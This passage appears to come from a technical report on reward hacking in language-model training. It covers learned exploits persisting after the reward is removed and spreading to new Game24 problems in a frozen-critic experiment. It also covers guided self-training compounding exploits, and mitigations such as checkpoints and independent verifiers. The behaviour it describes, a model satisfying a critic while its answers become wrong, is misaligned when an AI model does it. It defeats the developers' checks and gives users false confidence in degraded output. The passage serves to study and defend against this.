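An exploit learned in training remains in the weights after the reward is removed. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, even with a corrected reward, so they checked the expert's score at intervals and stopped when it fell. Developers who keep earlier checkpoints can undo the damage if they notice it.

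Learned exploits can also spread to prompts outside the training set. In Han and colleagues' frozen-critic experiment, the final accuracy of 0.5 percent was measured on Game24 problems whose sets of numbers had never appeared in training, so the model had learned a general way to satisfy the critic that ruined its answers to new problems too. This experiment shows spread within one task. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning concerns the broader risk that learning to exploit rewards can lead to misaligned behaviour in other situations.

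Guidance can cause lasting damage if developers train on its output. RGRL makes every guided response more likely, including any that exploit the reward model, and the next round of guidance starts from the updated weights. In the self-training loop of Han and colleagues, the verifier filters out wrong answers that score well with the critic. An open-ended task without a verifier would need some other independent check before training, because the scores of the reward model that guided a response can't be used to find that model's errors.
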